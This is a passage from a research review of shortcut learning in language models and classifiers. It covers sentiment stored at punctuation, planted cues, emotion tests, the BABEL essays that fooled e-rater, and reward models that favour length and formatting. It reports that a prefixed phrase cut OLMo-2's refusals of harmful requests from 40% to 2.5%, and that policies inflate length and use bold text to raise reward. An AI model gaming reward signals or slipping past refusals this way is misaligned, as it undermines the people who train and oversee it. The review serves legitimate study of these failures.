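The party stories all follow one pattern, so Tigges and colleagues also tested Pythia-2.8b on sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. They added "Review Sentiment:" after each sentence and compared the model's scores for "positive" and "negative". They kept only sentences that contained a comma and that the model classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. Then they removed the sentiment direction by setting each token's value along it to the dataset average.

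| What they replaced with an average | Accuracy | Share of the margin above chance lost |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment direction at every token | 62% | 38/50 = 76% |
| Sentiment direction at commas only | 82% | 18/50 = 36% |
| All activations at commas | 81% | 19/50 = 38% |
| A random direction at every token | over 99% | under 2% |

The model's accuracy was 50 percentage points above the 50% expected from guessing. Removing the sentiment direction everywhere lowered accuracy by 38 points, and removing it only at the commas lowered it by 18 points, or 47% as much. The researchers had not specifically selected sentences whose commas come right after an opinion.

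The third row shows that replacing everything at the commas hurt performance barely more than replacing only the sentiment scores there, so for this task sentiment was almost the only useful information the commas stored.

The experiment used only sentences that the model had classified correctly, so accuracy could only fall, and some of those answers may have been lucky or only narrowly correct. The random direction partly controls for this, but as in the study by Khan and colleagues, the control is weak because removing a random direction disturbs the activations less.

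The researchers also did not test whether commas are special. They did not remove the direction at an equal number of other neutral tokens, such as "the", which can collect information from earlier words in the same way. In the party stories, attention heads drew on the comma, which suggests that commas do have a particular role, but those were different texts. The researchers repeated the party-story experiment with larger models, up to about 7 billion parameters, but they report the comma test on real reviews only for Pythia-2.8b.

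### Telling a summary from a comma detector

If deleting a comma from a review changes a model's answer, the model may have learned to associate commas with one of the labels, as the classifiers of 2002 did with question marks. Or it may have stored the reviewer's opinion at the comma and lost it when the comma was deleted. Researchers can distinguish these explanations by editing the model's activations, but not by deleting the comma alone.

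| Change | If the activations only register that there is a comma | If they hold a summary of earlier words |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the comma from the text | The answer may change | The answer may change |
| Set its activations to zero | The answer may change | The answer may change |
| Replace them with the average for commas | The answer stays the same | The answer gets worse |
| Swap them with those of a comma in a text with the opposite sentiment | The answer stays the same | The answer moves towards the other text's |

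The clearest test of whether a model stores sentiment at commas is to swap the activations there between two sentences. "John loves parties," and "John hates parties," have a comma in the same place, so a comma detector would produce the same activations in both, and swapping them would do nothing. In Pythia-2.8b, swapping the values at the punctuation had nearly as much effect as changing the words. Replacing activations with the average for commas is a similar test, since the average still identifies the token as a comma but no longer reflects the sentiment of any particular review.

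A successful swap doesn't by itself show that the comma holds sentiment, because the comma might hold a copy of the word "hates" instead. In the film reviews, removing only the sentiment direction at the commas caused nearly all the drop in performance, which is evidence that the commas do hold sentiment. The direction also responds to negation, at least in GPT-2 small, so it reflects more than which words appear.

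Language models also seem to contain features that detect punctuation itself. In *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026) mapped 36,864 features that a sparse autoencoder had extracted from a small model, SmolLM2. In a cluster related to punctuation, one feature was active on full stops and ellipses at the ends of sentences, and another on dashes and list markers. A language model wrote these descriptions after seeing 16 examples per feature, so they are guesses about what activates each one. Checking that the first feature ignores the words before a full stop would require swapping those words and measuring whether its activation changes.

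Another reason to replace activations with their average instead of zero is that a model may keep a constant at punctuation. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) describes a few extremely large activations that occur at the first token of a text and, in some models, at marks that separate parts of a text. It reports that they vary little from one text to another and act as fixed biases, numbers that the model adds regardless of the input. It suggests that such marks are suitable places to keep them because the marks have little meaning of their own. Setting the activations at a full stop to zero would delete this constant along with any summary stored there, so the damage would be hard to interpret. Replacing them with their average would keep the constant.

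### How much a full stop contains

Later studies looked for more than sentiment. In *LLM-Microscope*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) tried to reconstruct all the preceding text from the activations at a single token. They combined that token's activations from all layers and trained a copy of the language model to generate the earlier text from them. On Wikipedia passages, reconstruction worked best from punctuation and determiners such as "the", and worst from nouns. The pattern held for models from the OPT, Phi and Llama families.

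They take this as a sign that models use such tokens to collect context. Another possible reason is that full stops and "the" are so common that the trained copy was trained on far more examples of them than of any particular noun. The result for "the" makes the missing control in the film-review experiment more important, since commas may be only one of many places where a model stores information about earlier words.

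Razzhigaev and colleagues also deleted punctuation from test questions for four models. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, accuracy fell by 0.7 to 1.4 percentage points. On BABILong-4k, where the relevant facts are scattered through up to 4,000 tokens of irrelevant text, it fell by 2.9 to 5.1 points. The larger drop on long texts fits the idea that punctuation helps a model carry information forward. But removing punctuation also makes it harder to tell where one fact ends and the next begins, which would matter more in a long text too. Accuracy still fell when the researchers had GPT-4o delete only tokens whose loss left the meaning intact. However, GPT-4o could delete common words as well as punctuation, so the share of that drop due to punctuation is unknown.

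McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested how precisely the activations at a full stop preserve the sentence before it. They used seven models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, and sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", built from 80 occupations and 16 verbs. A small network trained to read the activations at the full stop recovered every word of these sentences, in the right order, in every layer they examined. About 100,000 sentences of this form are possible, so the activations must differ greatly depending on what precedes the full stop. For more complicated sentences, such as "The polite runner avoided the magician after the sailor hired the photographer", the network typically recovered more than half exactly.

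The researchers also edited these activations by subtracting the part that represented one noun in its position and adding the part for another. The network then read out the new noun almost as reliably as it read unedited sentences. But as they point out, this network was newly trained to read the activations, so, as is usual with probes, the experiment doesn't show that the language model itself uses what is stored there.

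Another of their experiments suggests that a model may not always need the stored copy. They had GPT-OSS-20b do tasks such as turning a sentence into the passive, and edited its activations to replace one word with another. The model generally responded as if the input had contained the new word. It did so almost as often when they edited the activations only at the word itself and not at later tokens, so the model mostly seems to have taken the word from its original position in these tasks. A summary is probably more useful for judging sentiment, which requires the gist of a clause, than for repeating its exact words.

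### Whether models use what is stored there

Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, tested directly whether language models use the information they store at punctuation. They trained GPT-2 small, a DeepSeek model with 1.3 billion parameters and a Gemma model with 2 billion to answer "true", "false" or "unknown" to small logic puzzles such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?" In one layer at a time, they set the activations at all full stops and question marks to zero, or kept only those and set everything else to zero. The punctuation is necessary at a layer if accuracy collapses in the first case, and sufficient if accuracy stays high in the second.

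Punctuation was both necessary and sufficient in 5 of GPT-2's 12 layers, in 1 of DeepSeek's 24 and in none of Gemma's. The question mark alone was sufficient in GPT-2's last five layers, but this is unsurprising because the puzzles end with the question mark and models of this type normally produce their answer from the last token. Whatever that token is, its activations must contain the answer by the final layers. Setting activations to zero also can't show whether a token holds a summary of the text or a constant that is the same for every text.

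The researchers' other experiment avoids both problems. They took two puzzles, one beginning "Dave is nice." and the other "Ben is purple.", replaced the activations at the first full stop of one with those from the other, and asked whether Ben is purple. DeepSeek gave the answer that fitted the inserted activations about 60% of the time when they made the swap in layer 4, and about 20% in other layers. GPT-2's rate also peaked in layer 4. At about the same depth, swapping the sentence's words but not its full stop lost most of its effect, as if the information had moved from the words to the full stop.

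In Gemma, swapping the full stop had almost no effect. Chauhan and colleagues suggest that this may be because Gemma can process longer texts than GPT-2, or because its developers trained it to imitate a larger model. Yet Tigges and colleagues found that punctuation had a clear effect in a Gemma model of the same size, and McCoy and colleagues could read sentences from the full stops of a much larger one. The methods may explain the difference. Chauhan and colleagues replaced a single full stop in one layer and left the words in place, so Gemma could still get the original information from them. Tigges and colleagues changed the values at four punctuation marks and kept the attention patterns fixed, so the model could not shift its attention to the words.

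## Language models tested on planted cues and on emotion without emotion words

A language model can store a clause's sentiment at a comma and still base its answer on a surface cue. Reliance on such cues is hard to check in large models because people often use them as classifiers by describing the task in a prompt, perhaps with a few worked examples, so there is no labelled training set in which to count cues. Researchers therefore either plant a cue and see whether the model follows it, or remove the obvious cues from a text and see whether the model still answers correctly.

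### Cues planted in prompts and training data

In *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023) tested whether models pick up cues from the examples in a prompt. They gave GPT-2 and OPT models four labelled texts and added a trigger, such as the sentence "This is a shortcut.", to every example with one of the labels. They then added the same trigger to test texts with the other label. On film-review sentences, the accuracy of OPT-13B, the largest model, fell from 96% to 62%, and that of OPT-1.3B fell from 90% to 68%. Larger models often lost more accuracy, but not always. On product reviews, the same sentence lowered accuracy by 35 percentage points for OPT-13B and by 49 to 59 points for the three smaller OPT models.

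Prompts like these are ambiguous because the trigger matches the labels as well as the sentiment does. Following the trigger is a poor guess about what the user wants, but the examples don't rule it out. Such tests can also be scored incorrectly. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) reports that Gemma and Llama models often answered every example in the prompt in turn, so the scoring program mistook the answer to the first example for the answer to the test question. Correcting this error lowered the original Gemma model's average score from 0.596 to 0.546.

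Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, planted cues in training data. They inserted the word "honestly" into none of the one-star Yelp reviews, a quarter of the two-star ones and so on, up to all the five-star ones. BERT predicted the number of stars with 63% accuracy when the test reviews followed the same pattern, but 36% when the pattern was reversed. They also tried an opening sentence that usually named a country in good reviews and a city in bad ones. Reversing that pattern lowered accuracy from 65% to 38%.

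The countries and cities in the test were missing from the training data, so BERT had apparently learned to tell countries from cities. A shortcut can therefore draw on knowledge of the world as well as the form of a text. Zhou and colleagues also tested Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, and found that larger models weren't always more resistant to the cues. Newer models have since replaced all of these.

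### When two properties fit the labels equally well

In 2026, researchers studied which of two properties a model learns when either would explain the training labels. They trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, to sort passages into two categories, X and Y. One category contained only code written with Spanish text, and the other only English prose. The prompt didn't explain what the categories meant. When the researchers tested the model on Spanish prose and English code, it sorted the passages by language rather than by whether they were code or prose.

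They ran the same kind of contest with 37 properties, including formal style, lying, capital letters and a single planted word, which gave 663 usable pairs. For each contest they measured d, the average log odds with which the model sided with property A over property B on the new texts. They then looked for a single strength s for every property such that

d(A, B) ≈ s(A) − s(B)

If language had a strength of 8 and code a strength of 3, the difference would be 5, and the model would typically favor language at odds of e⁵ to 1, or about 150 to 1. With strengths estimated from all the other pairs, this formula correctly predicted the winner of a contest 92.4% of the time.

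Language was among the strongest properties, along with leetspeak, which replaces letters with digits. Lying, flattery and references to being an AI were among the weakest. In one test of lying against emotional tone, the model still sorted by tone when every sentence of a passage was an absurd falsehood. A lie detector trained on examples in which the lies also sound different may therefore well learn to detect how they sound instead of the lying.

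Sorting by either property fits the training labels perfectly, so these contests don't show that Qwen3 can't recognise code or lies. Naming the intended property in the prompt usually shifted the trained model towards sorting by it, but hardly affected probes. Adding a third combination to the training data, such as English code labelled as code, led to correct answers on the fourth combination in 69% of pairs. In a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, the safety-related properties were stronger, especially harmfulness. AI did most of the coding, and the researcher did not review the code in detail. The researcher put the chance that the overall account is correct at about 80%.

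Whether a model picks up a planted cue may also depend on how much it is learning from the texts that contain it. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) trained an agent, a language model that could run searches or Python code, on factual questions and maths problems. When the factual questions used in training contained a search-related tag, adding that tag to maths problems increased needless searches by 39.2 points on one test and 19.9 on another. When the maths problems used in training contained a code-related tag, adding that tag to factual questions had almost no effect, with changes between −0.3 and +3.8 points. The agent improved steadily at factual questions during training but hardly at maths, which may explain why only the search tag had a large effect.

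### Answers that follow sentence structure

A cue can also be the order of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech. In an example from *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025), a model answers "France" to both "Where is Paris located?" and "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which have their parts of speech in the same order.

To study the effect under controlled conditions, they trained OLMo-2 models on 21,606 facts drawn from Wikipedia. Each kind of fact, such as the country a place belongs to, had its own sentence structure. They then changed the words, or asked for one kind of fact using the sentence structure of another, such as asking for a country with the structure used for artistic genres. The table gives the accuracy of the 13-billion-parameter model.

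| Wording of the prompt | Structure used for that kind of fact | Structure from another subject area |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 94% | 40% |
| Synonyms | 93% | 42% |
| Opposites | 93% | 56% |
| Random words of the same types | 13% | 24% |
| Paraphrase | 84% | 50% |

The model did as well with opposites as with synonyms, so those words seem to have had little effect on its answers. But it rarely gave the right answer when given nonsense, unlike the model in the Paris example.

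The low scores in the last column result partly from the design. The researchers made every prompt vague to avoid hinting at the subject. In one structure, a place "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" something, which doesn't tell a reader whether to name a country, a continent or a capital. In training, the structure was the best clue to which of these the prompt called for, so using it would have helped a model answer correctly.

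Shaib and colleagues also tested existing models on Sentiment140, the set of tweets labelled by their emoticons. For each model, they grouped prompts by whether they had produced a correct answer, then replaced words in both groups with synonyms. GPT-4o then scored 69% with the prompts that had produced correct answers and 36% with the others. The scores were 100% and 44% for GPT-4o-mini and 85% and 48% for OLMo-2-7B, while Llama 4 Maverick scored 33% with both groups.

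They attribute these gaps to a learned link between sentence structure and subject. A simpler explanation is that a prompt that fails once is likely to fail again after someone changes a few words. The results show that the answers depended on phrasing, but the scores may be based on very few prompts. For example, GPT-4o-mini's four scores in the successful group are all multiples of one eighth.

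Shaib and colleagues call their results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative because they couldn't confirm that either model had trained on these prompts. They didn't test reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering, and newer models have since replaced the ones they tested.

Sentence structure also affected refusals, which amount to classifying a request as harmful or harmless. OLMo-2-7B refused 40% of 1,000 harmful requests. It refused 2.5% when the researchers added a phrase from a set of reasoning exercises to the start of each request. A phrase from maths exercises raised the rate to 48%, so added text doesn't always make the model more compliant.

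### Emotions with fewer emotion words

Removing cues from a text tests whether a model can classify it without them. *Hard Emotion Test Evaluation Sets for Language Models* (Sosea and Caragea, 2025) started with Reddit comments from the GoEmotions collection, labelled with 27 emotions, and posts from a cancer forum, labelled with eight. Five students rewrote the texts that BERT had classified correctly, trying to keep the meaning and emotion but express the feeling less directly. They stopped rewriting each text when BERT misclassified it or after four attempts.

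In one text, a man whose wife has left him writes "I am just broken" and reports a relapse after seven years clean. By the fourth version, he writes that he picked up old habits because of his wife's "not wanting to be with me." BERT's confidence in the label "sadness" fell from 0.78 to 0.23. The table gives F1 scores for the original texts and for the test sets after up to two and up to four rewrites.

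| Model | Reddit: original | Two | Four | Cancer forum: original | Two | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.59 | 0.23 | 0.05 | 0.73 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| XLNet | 0.58 | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.09 |
| RoBERTa | 0.58 | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.11 |
| eMLM (BERT with extra training on emotion words) | 0.61 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| OPT-IML, instructions only | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.48 | 0.15 |
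| OPT-IML, trained on the task | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.14 |
| ChatGPT, instructions only | 0.63 | 0.39 | 0.17 | 0.73 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| ChatGPT, with examples | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.17 |

BERT was bound to score near zero in the end because of how the test sets were built. They also include every text that BERT had misclassified from the start, 1,322 of the 3,067 Reddit comments. After four rounds, only 93 comments, about 3% of the total, remained that the students had tried and failed to get BERT to misclassify.

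The other models' scores are more informative, but they are also lower than they would be on a neutral selection of texts. Models trained similarly to BERT probably share some of its weaknesses. The 1,322 comments that nobody rewrote may include many with ambiguous or mistaken labels, which would lower any model's score. Separate results for the rewritten texts would have been more useful.

The rewriting did not remove all the emotion words either. Texts contained about 0.6 emotion words each after one rewrite, and those that needed a fourth still contained about 0.3 each. The students also added misleading words, as in sarcasm. By the fourth round, texts whose wording pointed to the wrong emotion were almost as common as those whose wording pointed to the right one. The scores therefore reflect both missing cues and false ones.

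Rewording alone lowered BERT's score only slightly, from 0.59 to 0.55, when Sosea and Caragea machine-translated the Reddit comments into German and back. But the translations kept most of the emotion words, and nobody had picked out the ones that fooled BERT.

The rewritten texts may also be harder for people. The fourth version of the relapse story leaves out that the man is "not seeing a point anymore", and someone reading only that version might choose regret or disappointment. Sosea and Caragea had other annotators compare 175 texts from each collection with their rewritten versions, and these annotators largely agreed with the students that the meaning and emotion were the same (Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement, was 0.75). But the models had to name the emotion in a single text, which is harder than comparing two.

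Sosea and Caragea report no human accuracy on the rewritten texts, so it is unclear how much of the drop is due to the models. With the contrast sets, people did about equally well on the original and altered film reviews. A similar result for the rewritten texts would be much stronger evidence that the models are responsible for the drop.

### Stories that never name the feeling

*AIPsy-Affect* (Keeman, 2026) removes emotion words more thoroughly. It contains 192 short stories that convey eight emotions only through events and behaviour. In one, a father finds that his daughter's college fund is empty and that his brother signed the withdrawals. He picks up the phone, puts it down and picks it up again. Each story has a neutral counterpart. In the neutral version of this story, the fund has grown by four percent, the brother co-signed the original account, and the father goes back to his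 spreadsheet.

A small classifier trained on GoEmotions rated the emotional stories as more emotional than the neutral ones, but it named the right emotion for only 5.2% of the emotional stories. It named the right emotion for 82.5% of a separate set of texts with emotion words.

Probes on larger models did far better with an earlier set of 96 stories. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) explains that each emotion in that set appears in three kinds of situation. Grief, for example, follows a death, a ruined career or the end of a relationship, so a probe can't identify it from a single topic. Keeman reports that probes on six Llama and Gemma models separated emotional from neutral stories with an AUC of 1.000. Their accuracy at identifying the emotion was only 1% to 7% lower than on texts with emotion words.

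This is good evidence that the models' activations reflect more than emotion words, but the perfect AUC doesn't show that the probes detected emotion itself. The emotional stories also contain more words such as "death" and "died". Keeman's published test statistic implies that VADER, the rule-based program from 2014, would separate the 192 stories from their counterparts with an AUC of about 0.69. The two versions of the college-fund story also differ in punctuation. They have 82 and 81 words, but the emotional one ends in three very short sentences and so has eight full stops to the neutral one's six. If many of the pairs differ in this way, a probe could use the difference. Training a simple classifier on word and punctuation counts from the same stories would show how well these features alone separate the two versions.

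Maheswaran and Desarkar (2026), in *A Unified View on Emotion Representation in Large Language Models*, found that in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, emotion directions taken from one dataset worked almost as well on others. The directions therefore don't depend on quirks of a single dataset, but they could still depend on words like "sad", which are common everywhere. The models were less capable at reasoning about complicated emotional situations, and asking them to think step by step mostly left their answers unchanged.

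### Hidden feelings and newer models

*Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested nine larger commercial models on apparent emotions and on hidden ones that a reader has to infer. All nine did worse on the hidden emotions in both Chinese and English. The table gives the accuracy of three of them.

| Model | Chinese: apparent | Chinese: hidden | English: apparent | English: hidden |
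|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 66.9% | 57.6% | 60.3% | 31.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.3% | 57.2% | 59.7% | 38.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 67.0% | 48.2% | 57.2% | 33.3% |

In one item, a senior employee calls a junior colleague's proposal immature without explaining how to improve it, and the colleague replies, "So do you have any specific suggestions?" Most models classified the feeling as grievance, but the intended answer was aversion or dissatisfaction. Many people might hesitate between these too, so judging how much of the gap reflects a weakness of the models requires knowing how well people do on the same items. The much larger drop in English suggests that something other than hidden emotion made the English items difficult.

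These three models date from 2025, and their developers have since replaced them. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) includes two small models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and the newer GPT-5.4-mini. It finds that, on GoEmotions, models reproduce the labels people choose better than the uncertainty in people's judgements. None of these emotion studies covers the strongest models of late 2026, so it is unclear whether those still do worse without emotion words.

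### Stock associations and implied opinions

A model can also find emotion where there is none. GPT-3.5 labelled "I'm surprised that it will be Monday tomorrow" as negative, with the explanation that the speaker wasn't looking forward to a new week of work or school. *To Labor is Not to Suffer* (Chen, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) gives this as an example of a stock association, in which the model responds to the feeling that usually goes with a word or situation.

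To see how common such errors are, they tested five language models on texts that people had labelled neutral. On 7,323 tweets, the share that a model called positive or negative ranged from 62.5% for GPT-4 Turbo to 90.2% for Gemma 2 2B, compared with 27.3% for a RoBERTa classifier trained on the same collection. On 12,748 neutral Reddit comments, RoBERTa's error rate rose to 57.2%, while the language models' rates ranged from 71.6% to 91.3%. So part of RoBERTa's advantage on the tweets probably came from learning how those annotators separated neutral tweets from emotional ones, which the language models had not been taught.

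Chen and colleagues also found moderate to strong correlations between errors and the share of words from categories such as work, money and death. These correlations may look more impressive than they are, because the researchers grouped the texts by their share of words from a category and gave every text its group's average error rate. Even a steady rise in the error rate from 60% in the lowest group to 70% in the highest could produce a correlation close to 1. The correlations also don't establish that the words caused the errors, as the researchers acknowledge. Replacing "Monday" with "Thursday" in the same sentence would be a more direct test.

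*Pragmatic Perspective on Assessing Implicit Meaning Interpretation in Sentiment Analysis Models* (Mustafin, 2025) tests swaps of this kind on sentences that only imply an opinion. "The keyboard is barely louder than the heartbeat" praises a quiet keyboard, but all four classifiers in the study called it negative. They gave the same answer when "keyboard" and "heartbeat" changed places, so they were probably responding to "barely louder than". "I recommend that the dishes be washed thoroughly" implies that the dishes were dirty, but three classifiers called it positive and one called it neutral.

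Another sentence described sharpening 100 pencils with a sharpener that "only" took the tip off one of them. A classifier called SiEBERT labelled this sentence positive, and it gave the same label when the sharpener took the tips off 90. Mustafin uses these sentences as illustrations and does not measure how often such errors occur. All four classifiers are small models of the BERT family, so the examples are weak evidence about large language models.

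## Essay graders and reward models that score form instead of content

A program that grades essays has to judge how well a whole text is written and argued, while a sentiment classifier only has to identify one opinion. Testing companies adopted essay-grading programs because human graders are slow and expensive. One of the best documented is e-rater, from the Educational Testing Service (ETS), which produces the GRE, a graduate school admission test.

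### What e-rater counts

E-rater computes about a dozen numbers from an essay and takes their weighted sum, much as the classifiers of 2002 did with words. ETS fits the weights to predict the scores people gave a large collection of earlier essays. *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays* (Cahill, Chodorow and Flor, 2018) lists the qualities the numbers are meant to represent, and *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* (Perelman, 2020) describes how e-rater measures several of them.

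| Quality | What e-rater measures |
|---|---|
| Vocabulary | How rare the words are and how many letters they have on average |
| Organisation | The number of "discourse elements", which Perelman equates with paragraphs |
| Development | The average length of those elements |
| Correctness | Errors in grammar, usage and mechanics |

The measures of organisation and development together reward long essays, because the number of paragraphs multiplied by their average length is the length of the essay. A 2016 version added measures of coherence, overall grammaticality and the use of sources.

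Perelman compares these measures to bookshelves. Someone whose walls are covered in books is probably well read, but the books may only be decoration, since interior decorators buy them by the foot.

### Nonsense essays with top marks

In 2014, Perelman and three students wrote a program called BABEL, which takes up to three keywords and generates an essay full of rare words and smooth transitions. One of its sentences reads, "The reprimand should, in any case, be rapacious, abhorrent, and enthusiastic." Perelman submitted 19 pairs of these essays to an ETS website where people can practise for the GRE. All 38 essays scored at least 4 on a scale from 1 to 6, and 16 got a 6.

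Of those 16 essays, 14 were between 950 and 999 words long. Perelman made the longer essays by mixing paragraphs from two generated texts. He takes the result as evidence that length matters, but he doesn't report the lengths of the other 22 essays. If most of those were just as long, the comparison provides little evidence for his claim.

On the real GRE, unlike the practice site, at least one trained person also graded each essay. If that person's score differed too much from e-rater's, a second person graded the essay and e-rater's score was dropped. A nonsense essay would therefore have been very unlikely to get a 6 on the real exam.

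### The reply from ETS

Cahill and colleagues at ETS confirmed the problem by using BABEL to generate more than 100,000 essays for 100 exam questions. The 2014 version of e-rater gave most of them a 4 or a 5, and none triggered its existing warnings for off-topic or repetitive essays. The 2016 version gave many of them lower scores, but the researchers said these were still much higher than the essays deserved. Scores did not change for a task that asks test takers to compare the arguments of two sources, even though this was the only task for which the new version measured the use of sources.

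Cahill and colleagues then trained a second classifier to detect the nonsense from the same measurements e-rater uses for grading. It made no mistakes on 41,260 test essays, about half of them student essays with e-rater scores similar to those of the nonsense essays. The measurements were therefore enough to identify the nonsense, and e-rater's failure came from how it combined them. BABEL used such rare words that its vocabulary hardly overlapped with the students'. A weighted sum treats extremely rare words as a sign of an extremely good vocabulary, whereas the new classifier could learn that they are suspicious.

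The detector flagged 90 of 434,656 essays from real exams. Human graders had given all but one of these the lowest score or judged them impossible to score.

Perelman objects that nobody needs the detector, since students can't run BABEL during an exam. But they can memorise rare words and pad their sentences, which he expects the detector to miss. Cahill and colleagues agree that no student is likely to write like BABEL, but they doubt that using less nonsense would work as well. They cite an earlier ETS study in which replacing up to 5% of the words in GRE essays with longer, rarer synonyms left 80% to 90% of the scores unchanged. Perelman replies that this is only ten words in a 200-word essay. Neither side tested essays by students coached to exploit e-rater, which would be the most relevant evidence.

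The ETS researchers also tried a measure closer to meaning. They calculated how related each pair of content words in an essay is, based on which words tend to occur together in news articles, and took the average. BABEL's essays averaged between 0.092 and 0.096 on the five tasks, and students' essays between 0.103 and 0.135. The measure helps catch essays that jump between unrelated subjects, but it doesn't depend on word order, so shuffling all the words in an essay wouldn't change its value.

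E-rater's errors may also affect some groups of students more than others. Perelman cites ETS studies in which E-rater scored GRE essays from mainland China more than half a point higher on average than human graders did, and essays by African Americans lower. The ETS researchers suggested that some Chinese students had memorised well-written passages that didn't quite fit the question. Perelman suspects that the cause is E-rater's error detection, which misses many article errors but is good at spotting non-standard verb forms. If he is right, the lower scores for African Americans have something in common with toxicity classifiers' false alarms on African American English.

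### Training a reward model on pairs of answers

A reward model grades answers written by a language model, and developers use its scores to train that language model further. Its own training data consists of pairs of answers to the same question, with a label for the one that people preferred. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, describe the usual method, which converts the scores R of two answers into a probability that the first is better:

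P(first preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

If a reward model gives two answers scores of 2 and 1, the predicted probability that the first is preferred is 0.73. Training adjusts the model to make the preferences in the data as probable as possible. Only the difference between the two scores matters, so the model has to learn properties that tend to distinguish preferred answers from rejected ones, and these don't have to be properties of the content.

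If people prefer the longer answer in 60% of pairs, a reward model whose only input is which answer is longer would do best by scoring the longer one ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, higher. A model that can also judge content should rely less on length, but judging content is harder to learn.

Scoring form instead of content has more serious consequences in a reward model than in an ordinary classifier, such as one that sorts film reviews without affecting how they are written. A language model trained on a reward model's scores changes its answers to raise them, so if longer answers score higher, it learns to write longer answers.

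### How much of the reward is length

Singhal and colleagues trained reward models on three preference datasets and used each reward model to train a language model with 7 billion parameters. In WebGPT, people compared answers to general questions. In Stack, the preferred answer to a technical question was the one with more upvotes. In RLCD, a language model wrote both answers, with instructions to make one worse.

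| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of always choosing the longer answer | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Accuracy of the reward model | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation between length and the reward model's score | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average answer before training on the reward (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average answer after training | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the rise in reward not explained by length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

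The WebGPT reward model exaggerated people's preference for longer answers. People preferred the longer answer only slightly more often than the shorter one, yet length accounted for about half the variation in the model's scores for answers to the same question (0.72² ≈ 0.52). Singhal and colleagues tracked individual pairs of answers through training and found a likely reason. The model's predictions stayed close to even odds for most pairs, and the pairs on which it became confident were largely those where people had preferred the longer answer. Its confident errors usually favored the longer answer.

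The researchers calculated the last row of the table by comparing answers of similar length from before and after training, grouped in steps of 20 tokens. On WebGPT, answers of a given length scored hardly better after training, so nearly all the improvement came from writing more. This comparison is shaky because few answers from before training were as long as the later ones. In a second run, a stronger penalty for departing from the original model kept the answers shorter. The share of the improvement not explained by length was then 15% on WebGPT, 57% on Stack and 19% on RLCD.

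They also replaced the reward model with a formula that depends only on length, 1 − |length/L − 1|, where L is a target length. With the WebGPT target of 156 tokens, an answer of exactly that length scores 1, and one half as long scores 0.5. Language models standing in for human judges preferred answers from the model trained with this formula to the original model's in 56% of comparisons on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD. Training with the learned reward models gave 58%, 58% and 63%.

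Singhal and colleagues tested whether the judges simply preferred long answers by having the original model write eight answers to each question and picking the longest. On WebGPT, these were longer than those from the model trained on the formula (141 tokens compared with 118), but the judges preferred them to ordinary answers only 48% of the time. Training on length had apparently changed other features of the answers too. The researchers suspect that the model had to become more descriptive to reach the target length because the penalty for departing from the original model ruled out padding and repetition. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the learned reward models added little to a length target than that the judges responded only to length.

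### Bold text, lists and exclamation marks

Layout can also raise a score. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) removed a single feature, such as bold text, from answers that had it. Several graders then compared the two versions of 200 answers for each feature. One grader was an LLM judge, GPT-4 Turbo, prompted to grade the answers. The table shows how often each grader chose the version with the feature, counting ties as half.

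| Grader | Bold | List | Emoji | Exclamation mark | Link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% | 80.5% | 87.3% |
| Skywork-Critic | 99.3% | 88.8% | 97.3% | 77.8% | 75.0% |
| ArmoRM | 98.0% | 50.5% | 55.0% | 34.5% | 27.0% |
| FsfairX | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15.0% | 28.5% | 64.5% |
| OffsetBias | 77.5% | 84.0% | 28.0% | 38.0% | 62.0% |

Every grader in the table favoured bold text, but the effect of an exclamation mark depended on the grader, much as its link with sentiment depended on the collection of reviews. GPT-4 Turbo usually chose the version with the mark, while FsfairX usually chose the version without it. OffsetBias, a version of FsfairX that other researchers had retrained to remove several biases, had a weaker preference for bold text than FsfairX but a stronger preference for lists.

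Zhang and colleagues hold that an unbiased grader would choose each version about half the time. That seems too strict. A list can make instructions easier to follow, and deleting a link may delete a source, so a mild preference for lists or links could be reasonable. It is harder to see why an emoji should determine the choice in 97% of comparisons. How often layout outweighs a difference in content is more important. Zhang and colleagues give examples in which GPT-4 chose a worse answer because of its bold text, but they do not report how often this happened.

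People share some of these preferences. In a dataset of votes by chatbot users, preferred answers averaged 192 words and rejected ones 160. Preferred answers also had more bold text, lists and exclamation marks. GPT-4's preferences were usually stronger, and it also favoured emojis and links, which people did not. The differences were smaller in a dataset in which GPT-4 rated helpfulness, honesty and other qualities separately. Zhang and colleagues think that asking about specific qualities may have reduced the influence of layout.

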